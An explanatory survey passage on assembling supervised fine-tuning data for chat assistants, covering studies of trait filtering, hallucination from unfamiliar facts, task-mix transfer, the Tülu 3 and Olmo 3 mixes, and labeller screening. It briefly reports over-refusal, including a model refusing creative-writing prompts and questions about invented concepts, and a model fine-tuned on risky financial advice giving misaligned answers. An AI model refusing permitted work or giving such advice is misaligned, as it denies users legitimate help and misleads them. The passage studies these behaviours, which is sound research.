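Kung and Peng's main experiments used a small model and academic tasks, and the result doesn't fully carry over to chat data. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score on generative tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, but lowered its classification accuracy by only 3.4 points. Alpaca evidently used the definition when the task was open-ended. The definition is often less necessary for classification because a short list of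 labels can show what the task is, while a passage of text alone doesn't show whether the user wants a summary or a translation.

### Removing the examples that seem to teach a trait

In a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee found that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted habit usually failed to stop a model from picking it up.

They started from Olmo 3 7B as it stood before supervised fine-tuning and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' own data. To save computation, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones alone. They chose seven behaviours:

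- bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- references to ethical theories
- politically liberal answers
- answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. The ranking methods included a language model that read every example and a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and tested the new model on 100 questions. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

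Targeted removal generally worked little better than random removal for every behaviour except refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. The ranking methods could work on other data. In one test, a model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless examples gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language-model judge ranked highest cut this to 0%, while random removal cut it only to 13.9%.

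Rosser and Lee think most of these habits were probably in the model before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant-like character. On this view, any training that makes the model act as an assistant brings out the whole character. Olmo 3 had already seen conversations and worked reasoning in a late stage of pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned it on coding problems alone, it still became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides. This experiment nearly replicates the single-task result on a newer model, although it measured particular habits and not the general quality of answers. It may instead be that many unrelated examples each teach a little of the habit, so no filter can find them all. The researchers consider this less likely for Olmo 3 but have not ruled it out.

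Refusal, by contrast, did not increase at all with coding-only training, and it returned when the team added the examples that ranked highest for refusal. Fine-tuning seems to have taught refusal directly. Similarly, the LIMA model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts after training on only 13 examples of refusals and partial refusals.

The study has some weaknesses. The cut-down model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, versus 98% for the released Olmo 3. Also, under its published instructions, the language-model judge had to look for indirect influence and ignore an example's topic, so it may have missed some examples that directly showed the habit. The problem with the judge doesn't affect the bold-text experiment, which is the most convincing negative result.

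### What the examples do change

In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the training answers clearly affected how long a model's own answers were. They built one training set from a model's fact-checked answers and a second the same way, but prompted for longer drafts first. When the two resulting models wrote 500 short biographies, the one trained on the longer answers made about a third more claims.

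A model may use a format from its training data in every answer, as the maths model did with its hash signs, or only when the prompt calls for it, as the LIMA model did with headings. The difference is probably due to how varied the training examples were. Every maths answer ended in the same way, so the data did not link that ending to a particular kind of request. The structured examples each followed different instructions, so the model could predict the right layout only from the instruction.

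Tone is harder to assign to one cause. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own demonstrations in a uniform voice, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. This reduced the variation between human writers, and early tests suggested that the consistency improved the model. But Rosser and Lee's results suggest that an assistant can get much of its tone from pretraining, in which case editing the demonstrations may not remove it.

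Examples also teach a model when to attempt an answer, which matters most for factual questions.

### Open questions and unfamiliar facts

Suppose a labeller answers an open QA prompt with a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. When trained on that answer, the model may memorise the fact, but it may also learn to give confident answers without any basis.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the pretrained model factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", each in ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then sorted the questions into four categories.

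| Category | Pretrained model's performance | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Likeliest answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Likeliest answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some random samples | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Training that stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, did little damage because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it was worse at questions it could previously answer. A linear formula described the accuracy on test questions well:

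$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the training facts are unknown, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Long training on only unknown facts lowered accuracy on highly known test questions from 95.6% to 55.8%.

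Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts, which were the easiest. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of facts affected how well the model used its existing knowledge.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model answers questions beyond its knowledge. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's guesses moved towards an even split between B and C. It had learned a default for unfamiliar questions that matched the mix of answers to such questions in its training data.

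A developer can train a model to give a better default answer to unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions gave that reply regardless of how familiar the question was.

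Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a set in which half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered all of them and got 43.0% right. Across all the questions, the share answered wrongly fell from 57% to about 22%, and the share answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

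#### Two explanations of the damage

Later work confirmed the effect on other models but questioned its cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. As a Qwen model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

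One explanation is that the model learns a general habit of guessing. Another is that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. To compare them, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million invented facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, so interference seems to explain most of the loss on known facts. Interference doesn't explain Kang and colleagues' result, which concerns questions the model could never answer, so both processes may well occur.

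The distinction affects the remedy. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples caused a smaller drop, from 82.0% to 79.5%, and with the penalty accuracy rose to 85.2%.

#### Known and unknown claims in chat data

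Real demonstrations mix many claims in one answer, so Becker and colleagues split each answer in their crowd-written dataset into claims and questioned the pretrained Qwen 3 4B about each one. The model could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge. They then trained versions of it on the same prompts, with different shares of known claims in the answers, and prompted each version for biographies of 500 people.

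| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals. The model learned to refuse often only when the other answers contained nothing unknown, which fits Kang and colleagues' account of a learned default. The share of correct claims barely differed between 0% and 50%, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. Part of the improvement at 100% comes from the model skipping obscure people. The test covers one model and one small dataset, and the training answers at 0% contained fewer claims.

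### Failures to look for, and how to test for them

Loss on held-out demonstrations won't reveal most of these problems. LIMA's answers, like InstructGPT's, kept improving while this loss rose. To find them, a builder has to read or score the model's answers separately for each type of prompt.

The easiest failure to see is a model using the same format for every answer, such as a bulleted list when the user asks for a single date. A simple test is to send prompts that call for one word, a paragraph, a poem and a table, then count the bullets, bold phrases and stock openings in the replies to each type. Some prompts should explicitly ask for a format that is rare in the training data. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of instructions that conflict with training conventions in this way.

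| What the builder sees | Test |
|---|---|
| The style of one training task appears in other answers | Send prompts that are less and less like that task, and note where the style stops |
| Answers run on or repeat themselves | Count answers that reach the length limit or contain the same sentence twice |
| The model ignores the instruction | Keep the same passage and change only the instruction, and compare classification scores with random guessing |
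| It loses track of a conversation | Hold several conversations of five or more turns and score every reply |
| An unwanted habit survives filtering | Compare with random removal, and check whether the pretrained model has the habit when its reply begins as an assistant's would |
| It invents facts | Find questions that the pretrained model answers consistently, and ask them again after fine-tuning |
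| It refuses too much | Mix questions about invented things with similar questions that have answers |

A model needs to be tested for both invention and refusal, because it can improve on one by getting worse on the other. When Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from the training answers, the model refused 66.3% of questions about made-up concepts, up from 43.9%. But a smaller share of its refusals on that test were justified (71.4%, down from 79.0%). The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where the user wants invention.

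## Setting the proportion of each type of task

An assistant that has to write essays, fix code and solve equations needs a mixed training set, even though training on poems or recipes alone can teach a model to follow many other instructions. Usage data shows what share of requests each type of task makes up. A type's share of the training data need not match that figure, because some skills need many more examples than others and training on one type can raise or lower performance on another (transfer).

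### Maths, code and chat in one model

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, an influential early study of mixing, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets: 110,142 worked solutions to school maths problems, 20,022 coding instructions, and 86,060 conversations between people and chatbots. They trained on each dataset alone and on all three together, using all the examples or a fraction as small as 1/256. They tested the models on GSM8K (school maths), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10.

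The three skills improved at different rates. Chat ability appeared after about 1,000 conversations and then improved slowly, which fits the LIMA result. Maths kept improving as the team added examples. Code scores were erratic in the two smaller models, but in the largest they rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples.

With 1/256 of the data, about 840 examples in total, models trained on the mixture mostly beat models trained on one dataset, but with all the data they mostly did worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the result reversed between 3,400 and 13,500 total examples. The table gives that model's scores with all the data.

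| Training data | Maths | Code | Chat (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 11.1 | 10.4 | 5.88 |
| Maths only | 49.1 | 6.7 | 2.53 |
| Code only | 4.5 | 18.4 | 4.30 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 |
| Maths and code, then conversations | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 |
| The same, with 1/256 of the maths and code repeated in the second stage | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 |

Mixing lowered this model's maths and chat scores only slightly. Its code score fell more, by about six of the 164 problems. Mixing also cut the largest model's code score from 26.8 to 18.9, but it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's from 17.1 to 19.5, so the code results don't support a firm conclusion.

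Dong and colleagues also asked whether the conflict came from the amount of other data or from its ratio. When they kept all the conversations and varied the amount of maths and code, the chat score barely changed. The maths score depended on the number of maths examples in almost the same way whether the set held 1,344 conversations or 86,060. They concluded that amount matters more than ratio. The code score was again an exception and fluctuated as they added conversations, perhaps because many of them contained code in a different style. The conflict eased when they removed the conversations about code or maths.

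This conclusion applies to a developer who can keep adding data, because adding maths examples in these experiments made the training set larger. If the size of the set is fixed, each extra maths example replaces an example of another task, so the amount of maths data and its ratio to the other data change together.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained on maths and code first and then on conversations lost much of its maths ability. Adding just 430 maths and 78 code examples to the conversation stage recovered more than half of that loss.

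### Transfer under a fixed budget

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, studied the fixed-budget case in 751 fine-tuning runs. They wanted to vary the type of task while keeping the subject matter the same, so they drew their main data from a single narrow collection, 110 papers on motor control and its disorders. GPT-5-mini turned passages from the papers into questions and answers of eight types:

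- filling in a blank
- multiple choice with one right answer
- multiple choice with several right answers
- matching terms to definitions
- writing definitions
- explaining causes
- multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence
- critiques of a study's methods.

The training examples came from the 88 oldest papers and the test questions from the 22 newest. Every run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the types in its mix. The researchers left the tested type out of every mix, so the score measured only what the model had learned from other types. They used five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model with 24 billion.

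For each target type $T$, they fitted a simple additive model to the results:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on the target after training on the mix $M$, and $\mu_T$ is a baseline. The indicator $z_S$ is 1 if the mix contains type $S$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the change in accuracy from including that type, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Siboni and Rostami call the full set of effects a transfer map. They report each effect relative to the average type, so a value of +5 means that accuracy rises by 5 percentage points when the type replaces an average one. The table shows some of the effects for Qwen3 32B.

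| Pair | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, multi-hop questions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Causal explanations, multi-hop questions | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| Critiques, multi-hop questions | −9.7 | −3.9 |
| Critiques, causal explanations | −2.4 | +3.1 |

Training on definitions helped the model answer multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions made it worse at definitions. Adding multi-hop questions to a mix also lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points in absolute terms, so the second effect doesn't come from the comparison with an average type. Such clear reversals were uncommon, with 3 among the 28 pairs for Qwen3 32B and 4 for Mistral. More often, the two effects in a pair had the same sign but different sizes.

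The asymmetry undermines the common shortcut of training on whatever looks most similar to the target. A similarity score is the same in both directions and doesn't indicate whether training on one task helps or harms another. For the multi-hop and critique targets, mixes chosen by similarity scored 3 to 10 points below mixes of the same size chosen from the map.

To choose a mix, the researchers kept every type whose estimated effect on the target was positive. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3 32B, they kept four types: blanks, matching, definitions and causal explanations. The map predicted that this mix would beat equal shares of all seven available types by 9.9 points. Over three pairs of runs, it scored 11.9 points higher on average (34% against 22%). The model scored 20% without any fine-tuning, so training on the equal mix barely improved it on this task. Dropping critiques accounts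 for at least three-quarters of the predicted gain.

Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before running the tests. Across eight combinations of model, corpus and target, the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. In two of the eight, both involving causal explanations, the map predicted a small gain but the result was a slight loss, though neither loss was statistically significant.

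Nobody yet knows why critiques do so much damage. Length is not the reason, because their reference answers average 37 words, about as many as those for definitions (32) and multi-hop questions (35), both of which mostly help.

### Why evidence that more tasks help is ambiguous

Several earlier studies, including work on the FLAN collection, found that models trained on more tasks did better on unfamiliar ones. Developers have taken this as a reason to include every task they have. Siboni and Rostami prove that one cannot tell from such evidence whether the improvement comes from variety or only from the average added task being useful.

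Suppose a model scores 20% on a target before training, and a developer can choose from three types of task. Each possible mix gives the accuracy shown below.

| Mix | Accuracy | Average for mixes of this size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | |
| B | 23% | 22% |
| C | 17% | |
| A and B | 29% | |
| A and C | 23% | 24% |
| B and C | 20% | |
| A, B and C | 26% | 26% |

Average accuracy rises by 2 points with each added type, from 22% to 24% to 26%. Variety itself could have no effect, with the three types changing accuracy by +6, +3 and −3 points. Or each type could bring a 2-point bonus for variety, plus its own effect of +4, +1 or −5 points. Both explanations give the same accuracy for all seven mixes, so no experiment with these mixes could show which is right.

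In general, let $\gamma$ be the bonus per type and $d$ the number of types in the mix. Adding any number $c$ to the effect of every type raises the mix's predicted accuracy by $cd$, and reducing the bonus to $\gamma - c$ lowers it by $cd$. A researcher can therefore move any amount from the bonus to the individual effects without changing any prediction. This assumes that each type can have its own effect, which is hard to deny for tasks as different as definitions and critiques.

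In the example, the developer should train on A and B, which gives 29%, and leave out C. The rising average does not show this. The real runs followed the same pattern. On Qwen3 32B, each added type lowered accuracy on definitions by 0.8 points on average. On the same model, which types were in a mix explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on the reasoning targets (causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques), while the number of types explained 11%.

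### How far the transfer map carries over

The effects were similar across models. Those for Qwen3 32B correlated at 0.88 with those for Mistral and at 0.76 to 0.92 with those for the smaller Qwen3 models. Mixes chosen on the 32B model beat equal shares in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models, by 4.4 points on average. A team can therefore probably experiment on a small model and apply the results to a larger one.

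The map did not hold for a second corpus, made up of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. That corpus's map had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.55 with the original maps, and using it to choose a mix brought no gain over the widest mix tested. The second corpus was also much smaller, with a tenth as many test questions, so the difference could be due to the subject or to a shortage of data. Either way, the finding that critiques harm multi-hop questions may not apply to ordinary chat data.

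The scoring is another weakness. For written answers, a program marked the model's answer correct if it scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of sentence similarity to an answer from GPT-5-mini. Layout can affect such a score. In the test of critiques on Mistral, 94% of answers from the model trained on an equal mix had more than one sentence, compared with 0.2% from the model trained on the selected mix. When the researchers counted only single-sentence answers, two of the eight effects disappeared or reversed. The two largest effects, including the rise from 22% to 34%, remained.

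A narrower mix also has more examples of each type, with 1,500 per type in a four-type mix and 857 in a seven-type mix. This probably isn't the main reason for the gains, because three-type mixes chosen by similarity had at least as many examples per type as the map's choices and still did worse on multi-hop questions and critiques. All the runs used low-rank tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. Full fine-tuning changes the model more freely and might have larger or different effects.

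The main difficulty for an assistant's developer is that each column of the map applies to only one target task. On the other tasks, the selected mixes scored on average 2.4 points lower than a mix with equal shares. Developers can also usually include examples of the target task, which these experiments never did. The experiments therefore show which other types are worth adding, but not how much of the target type to use.

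### Building the Tülu 3 mix by trial

The best-documented mixes for general assistants come from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers set the proportions mostly by experiment and judgement. Their Tülu 3 set has 939,344 demonstrations. They built it as follows:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on their previous mix and noted the skills on which it lagged behind the best models.
2. For each of those skills, they looked for the data that gave the highest score, ignoring every other skill. This gave a rough ceiling for each.
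3. They combined these specialised mixes into one.
4. They added datasets for skills that still lagged, removed weak datasets and cut down very large ones, retraining after each major change.
5. They removed training data that overlapped with the test questions, which lowered the scores slightly.

Once the mix was final, the researchers removed one part at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without it. In the table, "persona data" means prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the point of view of many invented people, covering maths, code and precise instructions. WildChat contains real conversations.

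| Training data | Average of 12 tests | School maths | Precise instructions | Open-ended chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

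Each part of the training data mainly supported the skill it was meant for. Removing the safety data cut the safety score by 18 points and left most other skills about the same.

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so a drop of more than a point is probably real. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a single run at that size could not have detected the effect of removing any one of these parts.

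### The Olmo 3 Instruct mix

Ettinger and colleagues, also at the Allen Institute, used a procedure that took less compute for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. They started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. They ran these tests on the earlier Olmo 2 model.

| Training data | Average of 8 tests | School maths | Code | Open-ended chat | Precise instructions |
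|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 29.0 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| + WildChat | 30.9 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| + precise instructions | 30.7 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| + maths | 29.3 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| + code | 28.7 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| + safety | 27.0 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |

Transfer also seems to depend on direction in this data, which is much closer to what a chat assistant needs. Precise-instruction data raised the maths score by 12 points, more than maths data did, likely in part because the maths test requires a final answer in a form that a program can find. Maths data lowered the instruction score by nearly 8 points, and every other addition except precise-instruction data also lowered it.

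Adding safety data cut the code score from 23.2 to 14.0 in this test, whereas removing it from the Tülu 3 mix had little effect on other skills. Safety examples made up about 12% of the Tülu 3 mix but up to half of the training set in this test. Some data may do harm only when it makes up a large share of the mix, so the rule that ratio hardly matters has limits.

The developers kept at least some of every category they tested because each one had helped on at least one benchmark. This standard is lenient because, with eight benchmarks and a single run per category, a useless dataset would probably beat the base mix on at least one benchmark by luck.

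The next table compares the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct mixes, using counts in the developers' own dataset lists.

| Type | Tülu 3 examples | Share | Olmo 3 Instruct examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,000 | 36% | 270,000 | 13% |
| Code | 142,000 | 15% | 329,000 | 15% |
| General chat | 117,000 | 12% | 310,000 | 14% |
| Safety | 111,000 | 12% | 110,000 | 5% |
| Academic tasks, science and tables | 105,000 | 11% | 199,000 | 9% |
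| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% | 100,000 | 5% |
| Precise instructions | 30,000 | 3% | 137,000 | 6% |
| Logic and other checkable reasoning | 0 | 0% | 470,000 | 22% |
| Use of tools such as web search | 0 | 0% | 228,000 | 11% |

The set more than doubled in size, mainly because of new reasoning, tool-use, code and chat data, so the changes in share are misleading. The share of maths fell by nearly two-thirds, yet the developers dropped only one maths dataset, of about 64,000 examples. Safety and multilingual data kept almost all their examples, but their share halved. For a growing set, the number of examples of each type is more informative than the percentages.

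Even these counts omit an earlier stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned to reason at length, on data that included more than 750,000 maths examples, rather than from the pretrained model. On an intermediate checkpoint, this earlier fine-tuning raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. A developer who copied the 13% share of maths without the earlier stage would be starting from a different model.

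The team also sorted prompts by topic, using the scheme from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations. They removed or cut back requests their model could not meet, such as making images, and surplus simple greetings. They reported that the model behaved better afterwards, but gave no measurement.

### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk compared

Developers usually test their own mix on their own model, so it is hard to tell which mix is better. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained the same models in the same way on Tülu 3 and on SmolTalk, a set of about 1.04 million examples that Hugging Face built for small conversational models. They used a language model to sort every example into one of 12 task types.

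| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 36% | 23% |
| Code | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
| Conversations with more than one turn | 5% | 70% |

These large differences in content had little effect on the scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.3 over 14 benchmarks after training on Tülu 3 and 51.4 after SmolTalk. More than half of SmolTalk's lead came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Tülu 3 was better for code, with 58.5 on HumanEval against 54.5. The two were level on school maths, at 74.4 and 74.8, although Tülu 3 has roughly 100,000 more maths examples. Adding maths data therefore seems to bring diminishing returns, at least for problems this easy. Tülu 3 had a small lead on a harder maths benchmark, 12.3 to 10.4.

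The benchmarks probably understate the difference between the two sets. They consist largely of questions with one right answer, and none of them tests whether a model can edit a letter over several turns, a type of task for which SmolTalk has far more data.

Djuhera and colleagues then tried to build a better set from both. They sampled about 100,000 examples from each and kept only those whose prompts and answers the language model rated highest for quality. This unintentionally changed the task mix, reducing information-seeking questions to 12% of the set, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. Llama scored lower on code and precise instructions than when trained on either sample. The team then put back 3,000 examples with slightly lower ratings from the depleted categories. Llama's code score rose from 48.8 to 51.2, but its instruction score fell from 64.4 to 63.9. A smaller model's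 instruction score rose from 49.2 to 52.5.

The full version, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples and averaged 51.6 on Llama. Its lead over SmolTalk is 0.2 points, less than the spread between random seeds for Tülu 3, which suggests that TuluTalk did about as well despite being 23% smaller. The accident with the filter is more useful to other developers. A quality filter tends to favour some types of task over others, so filtering within each type is safer than filtering across the whole set.

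### Two automatic methods

Trial and error becomes impractical when a pool contains hundreds of tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) proposes TaskMixPGM, a method that computes a share for each task without training on any mixtures.

The method starts by fine-tuning a separate model on each task. For each pair of tasks, it then checks how well the model trained on one task predicts the answers in the other, compared with the model trained on that other task. It does this in both directions and averages the results to get a similarity $S_{ij}$. The shares $p_i$, which must add up to 1, are those that maximise

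$$\beta \sum_i s_i\, p_i \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of task $i$'s similarities to all the tasks in the pool. The first term gives more weight to tasks that have a lot in common with the rest of the pool. The second is a penalty for giving large shares to tasks that resemble each other, so two near-duplicates end up splitting a share between them. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. Chanda and colleagues had to add a further penalty on concentrating the mix, because without it the solution put all the weight on one task.

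The method gave some weight to 206 of the 309 tasks. The shares were computed once, with Qwen2 7B, and then used to train three models. The table compares average scores on six benchmarks with the scores from equal shares and from shares proportional to the size of each dataset.

| Model | Training examples | TaskMixPGM | Equal shares | Proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 25,000 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 36.9 |
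| Qwen2 7B | 50,000 | 39.3 | 37.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25,000 | 27.9 | 26.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50,000 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25,000 | 48.2 | 36.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50,000 | 51.7 | 41.2 | 41.3 |

TaskMixPGM's gain is about 2 points on the two older models and 10 to 11 on the newest. With 25,000 training examples, nearly half of its lead over equal shares on Qwen3.5 comes from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, where TaskMixPGM scored 54.9 and equal shares scored 23.7. Fine-tuning on 25,000 examples cannot have taught the model that much. More likely, the equal mix disrupted the way the model answers such questions, in which case TaskMixPGM scored higher because it avoided that damage.

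The method has two drawbacks for anyone building a chat assistant. Its similarity scores are symmetric, so it cannot represent a task that helps another but is harmed by it. It also weights each task by its resemblance to the pool, so the result depends on what the pool contains. Here, it gave more than 60% of the weight to T0, the academic collection whose fine-tuned model lost to InstructGPT on customers' prompts. That mix may suit benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but the researchers did not test open-ended chat.

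As Siboni and Rostami describe it, the 2025 method ADAPT adjusts each task's share during training while keeping to a fixed number of tokens. It learns the shares from meta-gradients, which estimate how a small change in each share would alter the model's loss on held-out examples of the training tasks. This avoids training a separate model for every task. However, ADAPT relies on held-out loss, which was a poor guide to answer quality for both InstructGPT and LIMA. It also gives no direct guidance on types of request that have no training examples.

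### What to do with few training runs

For a team that can afford perhaps 15 or 20 runs on a small model, the evidence favours looking for harmful data before adjusting percentages. A sensible order is:

1. **Measure the noise.** Choose a starting mix and a fixed number of examples, and train on it three times with different seeds. Differences smaller than the spread between these runs mean nothing. The starting mix can follow usage data, with extra maths and code, since those skills keep improving for longer than chat does.
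2. **Remove one type at a time.** Fill the gap with a proportional sample of the other types, so that the size of the set stays the same. With eight types this takes eight runs. Score every type of task after each run, because the harm often shows up somewhere other than the skill the data was meant for.
3. **Cut the worst offender.** If removing a type clearly improves an important skill, train without it, and also with a quarter of it, using three seeds each. The smaller amount may keep the skill it teaches without the damage, as the second-stage maths and code examples did for LLaMA.
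4. **Add examples where a skill still lags.** New examples are better than repeated ones, and the developer should watch the number of examples as well as the share.
5. **Check the result at full size.** The ranking of mixes will probably hold on a larger model, but the size of the gains may not.

If a team has enough compute for 24 runs, training on 24 different combinations of task types and fitting the additive model is better than removing one type at a time, because every run helps to estimate every effect. In Siboni and Rostami's data, 24 randomly chosen runs gave 96% of the gain from the full set of experiments on Qwen3 32B and took about 22 GPU-hours. With only eight runs, the gain varied about five times as much from one random draw to another.

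The team will need to repeat some of this work for the comparisons used in preference training. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of coding prompts at that stage, the model got worse at code. They suggest that what a model learns from a comparison depends on the contrast between the two answers, which the type of prompt does not determine. They tried nine hand-picked mixes, and their choices beat a random sample.

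## Hiring labellers and collecting good demonstrations

Once a developer has chosen a task mix, writers answer the prompts. They decide how long each answer is, when to hedge and what to refuse, and the model learns to do the same. A developer who relies on people has to recruit and test candidates, instruct those who pass, review their work and replace those who do it badly. Since 2023, developers have also used other models to write many of the answers.

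### Recruiting and screening

Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Customers' prompts could touch on controversial or upsetting subjects, so the team wanted people who would notice harmful content. They scored candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers might arouse strong negative feelings, for example because they were violent, sexual or political. The researchers had marked the same items and measured agreement.
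2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few prompts that needed tact, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team wanted broad coverage but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

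The team looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice of labellers was partly subjective.

Many people who should fail a short test of this kind will pass it. A candidate whose true rate of agreement with the researchers is 70% has about a 31% chance of scoring 75% or higher on a 40-item test. Cutting that chance to 7% takes around 200 items.

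The first two tests also favour people who already think like the researchers. That should make the data more consistent, but it is unclear how much it did, because a second group of labellers, hired from the same suppliers without any test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group.

Nineteen of the contractors, fewer than half, answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Just over half gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. This group probably includes the Bangladeshis, because the published list of options has no South Asian category. The survey doesn't show how much of the data each person produced.

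### Instructions and the change of priorities

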